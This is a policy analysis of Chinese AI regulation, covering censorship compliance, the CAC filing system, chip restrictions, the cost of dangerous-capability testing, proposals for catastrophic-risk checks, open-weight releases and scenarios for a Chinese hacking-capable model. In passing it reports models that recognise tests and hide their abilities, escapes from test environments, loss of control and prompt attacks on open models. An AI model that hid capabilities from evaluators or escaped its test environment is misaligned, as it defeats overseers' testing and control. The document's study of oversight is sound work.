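Yu's early comparison provides some support. When she asked Qwen on its Chinese platform whether China has the rule of law, it produced nonsense, including "the rule of Frosty" and the Chinese words for "tomato trade". On Hugging Face, where censorship was lighter, Qwen answered the same question sensibly. Several Chinese models also refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China. Yet she found that the best Chinese models came close to ChatGPT on subjects that did not trigger censorship.

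Most of what a frontier model learns has little to do with Chinese politics. Fu and colleagues noted that only 1.3 percent of websites are in Chinese, compared with 59.8 percent in English, but did not think this held Chinese models back much. Facts are the same in any language, and developers can translate text or change the order in which a model learns from different languages. Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* (2024) presents Chinese-language data as a bigger problem, citing its lack of depth and diversity. But a model can learn programming or chemistry from foreign text that Chinese censors never edited. Woo reports that Chinese companies use foreign sites such as Wikipedia, and that their models scored well in international rankings, including for coding, despite the censorship.

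Kimi K3 was among the world's best models in July 2026, which makes a large general loss of performance from compliance unlikely. A small loss cannot be ruled out, because no published experiment compares two models that differ only in whether the developer removed politically sensitive data. Rankings based on code and mathematics would also not detect damage to a model's knowledge of history, law or current affairs. Compliance makes a model less useful to an investor who wants a frank analysis of Chinese politics, though a programmer may notice no difference.

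### Chains or a helping hand?

Qi also predicted that the rules would overburden providers and put off users, who might fear getting into trouble for what a chatbot wrote. She expected documentation to take staff away from fixing bugs, and small companies to suffer most. But she thought regulators might soften the rules, since they had called the Measures "interim" and the technical requirements were only a draft.

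In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules do little to protect the public. They serve mainly to signal to companies, investors and local officials that the state supports the industry, and to help these groups coordinate. The state has little reason to hold AI companies back because it also invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls and a weak economy made it even less willing to regulate strictly. In Zhang's view, this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but it also risks accidents that regulators are too slow to prevent.

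Zhang's account explains the softening of 2023 and the subsidies well. Political control requires Chinese developers to censor their chatbots, but it also protects them from competition with ChatGPT at home, a benefit that Qi underestimated. Qi feared that frustrated users would switch to foreign services, but by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and the major American models remain largely unavailable in China.

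Enforcement seems less lenient in 2026. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the founder of the chatbot app Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic output. AI companions with a million registered users must pass a security assessment, and app stores must check compliance before listing them.

These measures all target consumer products, and none limits the training of frontier models. "Chains" is therefore a fair description for a companion app or a small start-up, while Zhang's view fits the large labs better. Her claim of an advantage over American companies is less convincing, because those companies had no national filing system to go through, whereas Zhang herself calls China's pre-launch assessment a licensing requirement.

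### Confidence and control

The balance between control and support has changed several times. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing tightens control when it believes Chinese technology is strong and loosens it when it fears falling behind. A healthy economy makes tightening easier, because the country can better withstand the damage.

In 2020–22, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. During those years, the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote its first rules on algorithms. Conditions changed in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared as the economy slumped and the United States restricted chip sales to China. Regulators then softened the Interim Measures and put off a general AI law.

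DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. For the first time since 2017, confidence and the state of the economy pushed regulation in opposite directions. The Carnegie Endowment saw early signs of tighter control but did not predict which would have more influence.

Events up to the summer of 2026 mostly fit the theory. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes China's advances in July as putting American policy at a crossroads. By then, the CAC had opened its campaign against unfiled services and the companion rules were in force. Kimi K3 came out a day after the companion rules took effect, so it can't have prompted either, but DeepSeek's earlier success might have. Other evidence fits less well. Beijing was speeding up filing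 in February, when confidence was already high, and the companion rules deal with minors and emotional dependence, which would worry officials whether or not China was catching up.

Chinese models fell back in the rankings in the autumn, which makes that period a better test of the theory. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that they could end up as much as nine months behind. The theory predicts that Beijing will now loosen its rules, but the signs so far are mixed. On 3 November the state planning body promised faster AI legislation, while a month later a senior adviser insisted that development comes first. A new law could also promote the industry more than it restrains it.

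The theory has been harder to test since 2025 because, with the technology strong and the economy weak, either tighter or looser regulation would seem to confirm it.

### The cost of scarce chips

American restrictions on computing power affect training itself. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners abroad. Practitioners told them Huawei's chips are about two generations behind, and engineers must spend time adapting models to those chips. On 19 November 2026, Washington began requiring licences for large amounts of such computing power in overseas data centres.

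By a rough comparison based on Moonshot's own expectations, losing its overseas computing power would reduce its output more than a regulatory filing would. At its usual pace of one major model every six months, it would publish four in two years. If it lost all that computing power and the interval doubled to 12 months, it would publish two. A five-month filing would delay one Chinese service once but leave the number of models unchanged.

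Distillation had been one way around the shortage of chips. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset the chip limits. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late partly because American companies have made distillation harder, but the company has found a partial substitute in a new model design. According to The Business Times, it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said the design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

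None of the people quoted on these delays blamed Chinese regulation. That is weak evidence, since the reporters were writing about American measures and employees may hesitate to criticise Beijing. But the difference is large enough that filing is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### The cost of testing for catastrophic risks

The 2025 standard does not require dangerous-capability evaluations, so their cost has to come from the West. The only available estimate is a rough one, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Its author put the yearly budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add between 0.03 and 0.1 percent:

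- $25 million ÷ $75 billion = 0.03 percent
- $25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1 percent

People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs, which would be $250 million to $750 million. The estimate assumes that one model needs about one year of the nonprofits' work, and the training budget was a guess made before GPT-6 existed.

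The percentage also depends on the lab having a very large budget, because testing costs don't fall in proportion when a model is cheaper to train. The table applies the same $25 million to smaller hypothetical budgets, which are not estimates for any Chinese company.

| Training budget | Cost of testing as a share |
|---|---|
| $25 billion | 0.1% |
| $2.5 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 5% |
| $100 million | 25% |

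A similar estimate for China's content rules comes to just under $1.6 million, about a sixteenth of the $25 million for dangerous-capability tests. It includes $1.4 million for a year of a 20-person team at the assumed salaries, about $140,000 for a question bank, and the highest filing fee. The question bank is assumed to contain 80,000 questions, about as many as the largest that companies have reported, with each taking five minutes to write and check. That is about 6,700 hours of work, or a little over three years for one person paid 300,000 yuan a year. The estimate leaves out data filtering, annotation, computing and the cost of waiting, so the true gap is probably narrower.

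Adding Western-style evaluations could cost a Chinese lab more than its political question banks do, and the expense would be significant for a smaller lab. Some Chinese developers already pay for such tests. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu has said publicly that it uses the internet company NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that American chip limits make such testing less likely, because labs short of computing power skimp on it. Companies that want more chips have an obvious reason to say this, but the argument has some merit. Tests costing $25 million would take 5 percent of a $500 million budget but only 0.1 percent of a $25 billion one. Still, 5 percent is small compared with the essay's estimate of a tenfold American advantage in computing power, so the chip gap is a weak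 reason to skip testing altogether.

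## Whether the filing system could be used against catastrophic risks

A large lab could afford dangerous-capability tests, and the Chinese state already has a procedure that could include them. Before a launch, developers send officials documents, let them try the chatbot and wait until the officials are satisfied. Some specialists argue that the CAC could use the same procedure to learn whether a model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks. The argument is fairly strong for chatbots launched in China, but much weaker for models that a lab uses only internally and for weights that anyone can download.

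### The case for adding to the file

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI made an early version of this argument in *AI Policy in China* (2024). Ng said Chinese regulators had focused on social stability and data security, but that their tools would also work for other risks. If regulators came to worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, they could ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessment they already submit.

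Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, developed the idea into a full proposal, first published in October 2025. They start from goals Chinese leaders have announced. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, a new national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law also covers prevention and early warning. Zhang and colleagues liken their proposed measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

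Their main tool is the frontier safety policy, a developer's written commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to take planned precautions when a model reaches a set level. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its policy's threshold for help with weapons, so it strengthened its protections against jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights.

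Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators approve a filing only if the developer also submits a safety policy and tests the model for catastrophic risk. The policy would be added to the existing records on training data, annotation and monitoring, and would have to name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the precautions planned for each. The tests would be added to those for the 31 listed risks, and developers could use a set such as the one published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Regulators could let each company choose its own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and precautions themselves.

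The 2025 standard shows that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical pass marks, and TC260's 2024 requirements mentioned weapons and self-replication. Voluntary promises have worked poorly by comparison. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, eight had not published a safety framework by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it doubted that pausing alone would help. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to write such duties into binding rules.

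The state probably has the power to use the filing system against catastrophic risks. It can make Alibaba prepare thousands of questions about forbidden political topics, so it can also make the company test whether its models give help with pathogens. It is less certain that officials would learn enough from the tests, or that they want to.

### What a test account cannot show

Before launch, officials usually only log in to a finished chatbot, with its filters on, and ask it questions. A serious capability test may need the model without its filters, software tools, several days of computing and permission to retrain the model. Of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues list, only questions about dangerous knowledge resemble a question bank. The other two are tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much more people can do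 with the model than with other available tools.

The scoring would also have to change. The 2025 standard's pass mark for general output allows one bad answer in ten, but a capability test has to measure what an attacker could achieve over many attempts. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated break-in of a company network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

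Developers could run these tests themselves and submit the results, as they already do for content. This would avoid giving officials the weights, but the company with the most to lose from a bad result would be running the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing can lead to underreporting and that government-led testing can become rigid. They also accept that capability tests work best for dangers people have already foreseen. TC260 warns of models that recognise tests and hide their abilities, which would weaken both kinds of testing.

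### What Chinese testing bodies can do

China already has some of this expertise. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, has tested whether coding models help attackers. In its tests of 15 open-source models, people without expert skills got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT rated two of the 15 models as high risk.

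These results are much closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than anything in the filing standard, because they show what an unskilled person can obtain. But writing attack code is only one part of a cyberattack, and CAICT's report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. CAICT considered that harm from loss of control would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, so it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority. It made that judgement in November 2025, before the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026.

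In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A developer could therefore do well on the content questions that dominate filing even if its product still carried out harmful tasks.

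Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's tests. ChinAI describes a programme in which they register, undergo tests in June and July and receive certificates. However, the CAC decides on filings, and no published rule makes a launch depend on CAICT's results. The quickest improvement might be to require developers of frontier models to obtain a CAICT report before the CAC accepts their filings.

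Some labs also do relevant work privately. According to a press report cited by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but did not publish the results. If that is right, a filing requirement would at first mainly make DeepSeek show officials work it already does. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of that work.

### Expertise at the CAC

The CAC's own testers specialise in political content, but the agency doesn't need to employ every expert itself. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan names the CAC and the organisations under it as the best partners for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing of frontier models. For a broad conversation about AI policy, he recommends the NDRC.

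TC260, one of those organisations, set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests Zhang and colleagues want regulators to use. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a national centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The group therefore has people who could write a capability test, but the vice-chairs' organisations specialise mainly in networks and software, so biological tests would need outside help.

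TC260's list of priorities for 2026 includes agent safety, AI companions, data protection and grading AI applications by risk, but not testing new models for dangerous capabilities.

Chinese agencies can respond quickly to a technical danger once it threatens Chinese systems. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. By mid-March, the computer emergency team had warned that OpenClaw might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators had moved to restrict its use at state-owned firms and government agencies. But the agencies acted after people had started using OpenClaw, and a filing would have to catch the danger before then.

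### Before a launch

The research exemption is harder to get round, because filing gives officials leverage only over a company that wants to launch something.

The law professor Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, said in a Simon Institute interview quoted by ChinAI that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. She said oversight before that point depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

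Her account matters because she knows the system well and is generally sympathetic to it. By her account, the state learns of a dangerous result only if researchers look for one, recognise it and choose to report it. A lab under heavy commercial pressure has reasons to fail at each step. California's law at least requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

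A launch requirement can still influence earlier work, as it already does with training data. If the filing had to include capability tests from several stages of training, a lab that planned to release a chatbot would have to run the tests at those stages. But the CAC would see the results only when the lab filed, and a lab that never launched the model would not have to run the tests or submit results.

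Closing the gap fully would take a rule that applies to development itself. The 2026 ethics review measures already cover development, but they rely on each institution's own committee. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed stronger rules. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in an outline of their next model law, would require developers to monitor and assess foundation models for catastrophic loss of control throughout their life cycle. Zhang Linghan's colleagues want safety standards, early warning and accountability for extreme risks. Zhou Hui, who led the Academy's earlier drafts, would also let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

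These are scholars' proposals, and a general AI law may not pass soon. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan has argued that the legislature can also add AI duties to other laws as it revises them. In China Daily, Zhang praised the country's "small, fast and targeted" rules for keeping pace with technology. A short amendment on frontier testing would fit that approach better than waiting for a comprehensive statute.

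### Weights that nobody can recall

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Testing before publication is therefore more useful than any order the CAC could issue afterwards.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise. The government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable, though they may never have measured it.

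Chinese scholars have suggested several ways to decide which models stay closed. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a three-level scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May:

- Developers would file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with regulators.
- Frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls.
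- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

The scholar Huang Li wants a "negative list" that would bar the publication of models whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose a permanent centre to assess open-source models and track how they spread, though they do not think such models urgently need regulation yet.

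Huang's list would address catastrophic risk most directly because it is based on what a model can do. Chen's top level is broader and vaguer, and officials could use it to protect a commercial secret as easily as to stop a weapon. The October export draft adopted neither idea and would grant automatic licences to open-source releases.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. Webster adds that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. That cost is a real obstacle for amateurs, but a criminal group doesn't have to serve millions of customers, and one that collects ransoms may be able to afford hardware that a hobbyist can't.

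### Growth and the state's own uses

Officials may also prefer not to check models for catastrophic risks. In Angela Huyue Zhang's account of Chinese AI law, the state supports the industry and has little reason to burden it. Webster lists what Beijing gains from open models, including goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on expensive American rivals. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference in July told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in the industry as occupied mainly with chip restrictions, filing, content compliance and copyright rather than these risks.

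Several Chinese experts also told Webster that Beijing can be patient because American labs are about six months ahead and should encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to react. This reasoning works for dangers that appear in any advanced model, but less well for those that come from publishing the weights. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so Chinese labs are likely to encounter those dangers first.

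Officials who want growth could still require testing. They already accept delay and expense to control political content, and a major cyberattack using a Chinese model could hurt Chinese companies first. Webster notes that, short of a ban, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train a model to refuse certain requests. According to Webster, officials will restrict open releases only when risks they cannot reduce outweigh the benefits, and they could hardly judge this without capability tests.

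The state may also want the dangerous capability for itself. Security agencies that learned through a filing of a model that was exceptionally good at hacking could keep it for espionage. More revealing tests by the CAC would be more useful to those agencies, so better testing would not necessarily make anyone outside China safer. None of the proposals for reforming the filing system convincingly addresses this problem.

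### Three guesses about a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026, the day after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *China's Mythos Moment*, in which four writers imagined how Beijing would respond to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The article uses a fictional Z.ai model, GLM 6, in three scenarios.

In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, and security researchers discover only afterwards what it can do. The party tolerates the release because of the economic benefits, but tightens licensing so that officials check later models for hacking ability as well as political content.

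The second follows Anthropic's release of Mythos, which it first gave only to trusted organisations so that they could repair their systems. Z.ai brings the CAC a similar plan. Ministries and large state companies get the model first, while the Ministry of State Security searches for flaws it can exploit abroad. Officials keep evaluating the model because none of them wants to be responsible for releasing it, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.

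In the third, the CAC changes its registry rules in September 2026. Companies must report every major update, assess it for catastrophic cyber risk and give the government exclusive access. The state keeps the full GLM 6 and uses it against weaker countries. The rules are close to the reform that Zhang and colleagues want, since developers would have to test for a catastrophic capability before release. But the outcome is nearly the opposite, because the state uses the result to claim the model rather than to make it safer.

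The four writers disagreed widely about which outcome was likely.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan reasoned that open release brings China only diffuse benefits, while the possible harm falls on a security state that guards its hacking advantage. Aqib gave more weight to the release of Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny, although he thought developers would probably seek informal approval for a stronger model. Lily doubted that the party would expect state control to produce better models than private companies had, and warned that everyone qualified to brief the government also had a stake in the industry. Irene pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, such as its first nuclear weapons.

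These numbers are the judgements of informed people, not evidence about what will happen. The same four colleagues had the same news, and their estimates of the chance of secret state use ranged from 10 to 45 percent.

### What has happened since July

Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. That fits the first scenario, but K3 was a weak test of it. In a joint American and British evaluation cited by Lawfare, K3 matched the best American models from about six months earlier.

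In August, GLM-5.3 came closer to the imagined case. It found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it completed 34.5 percent of tasks on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, compared with 39.5 percent for Claude Fable 5. Z.ai let security partners examine the model first and delayed releasing the weights, a form of staged access that resembles the second scenario. But the company chose the partners, no ministry is known to have had priority, and anyone could eventually download the full model.

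Officials became more explicit about the dangers but did not visibly change the filing procedure. In early September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the commerce ministry had discussed with developers the option of barring some models from public release. The October draft nevertheless kept open-source releases easy. There is no public sign of the registry change that ChinaTalk imagined for September.

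Events so far fit Aqib's and Lily's numbers slightly better than Irene's, but as Irene acknowledged, a secret model would leave no public trace. The main test has not come yet. Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, and his company's next flagship model is late.

### The minimum changes

The filing system would need five changes to work as a check on catastrophic risk. Officials could make some of them without a new law.

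| Gap | Minimum change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard's tests cover only content | Test frontier models for help with weapons and cyberattacks and for signs of loss of control, with filters off | TC260, in a revised standard, or the CAC, by asking for results during filing |
| Upgrades seldom appear in the filing record | Repeat the tests for every major new model | The CAC |
| No clear duty applies before a developer publishes weights | Treat publication as a launch, and test versions that hostile users could make by retraining | The CAC and the other ministries behind the Interim Measures |
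| Research and internal use are exempt | Make labs notify officials of the largest training runs, and test before wide internal use | The ministries, or the legislature |
| No published danger level stops a release | Set thresholds, the safeguards each requires, and a power to suspend | The legislature or the State Council |

The first three changes would cover misuse of released models if officials were willing to hold back a model that failed. Covering loss of control would also require the fourth, the notification rule, because officials would otherwise learn of a problem too late. They could borrow the export draft's computing threshold of 10^26 operations for that rule, though it would miss models with dangerous skills that were trained with less computing. The fifth would give developers a clear standard, whereas they now have to guess what content is allowed.

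Someone other than the developer would also have to check the results. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are the obvious candidates. Publishing at least a summary for each named model would let outsiders judge whether the thresholds were meaningful. It would also make it harder for the security agencies to keep a dangerous finding secret, which is one reason they might oppose it.

Revising the standard could be slow. TC260 issued its first requirements in February 2024, and the national standard based on them took effect 21 months later. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release three major models in that time. The CAC could move faster by asking for capability tests in its next round of filings, much as it introduced its political tests without waiting for a new rule.
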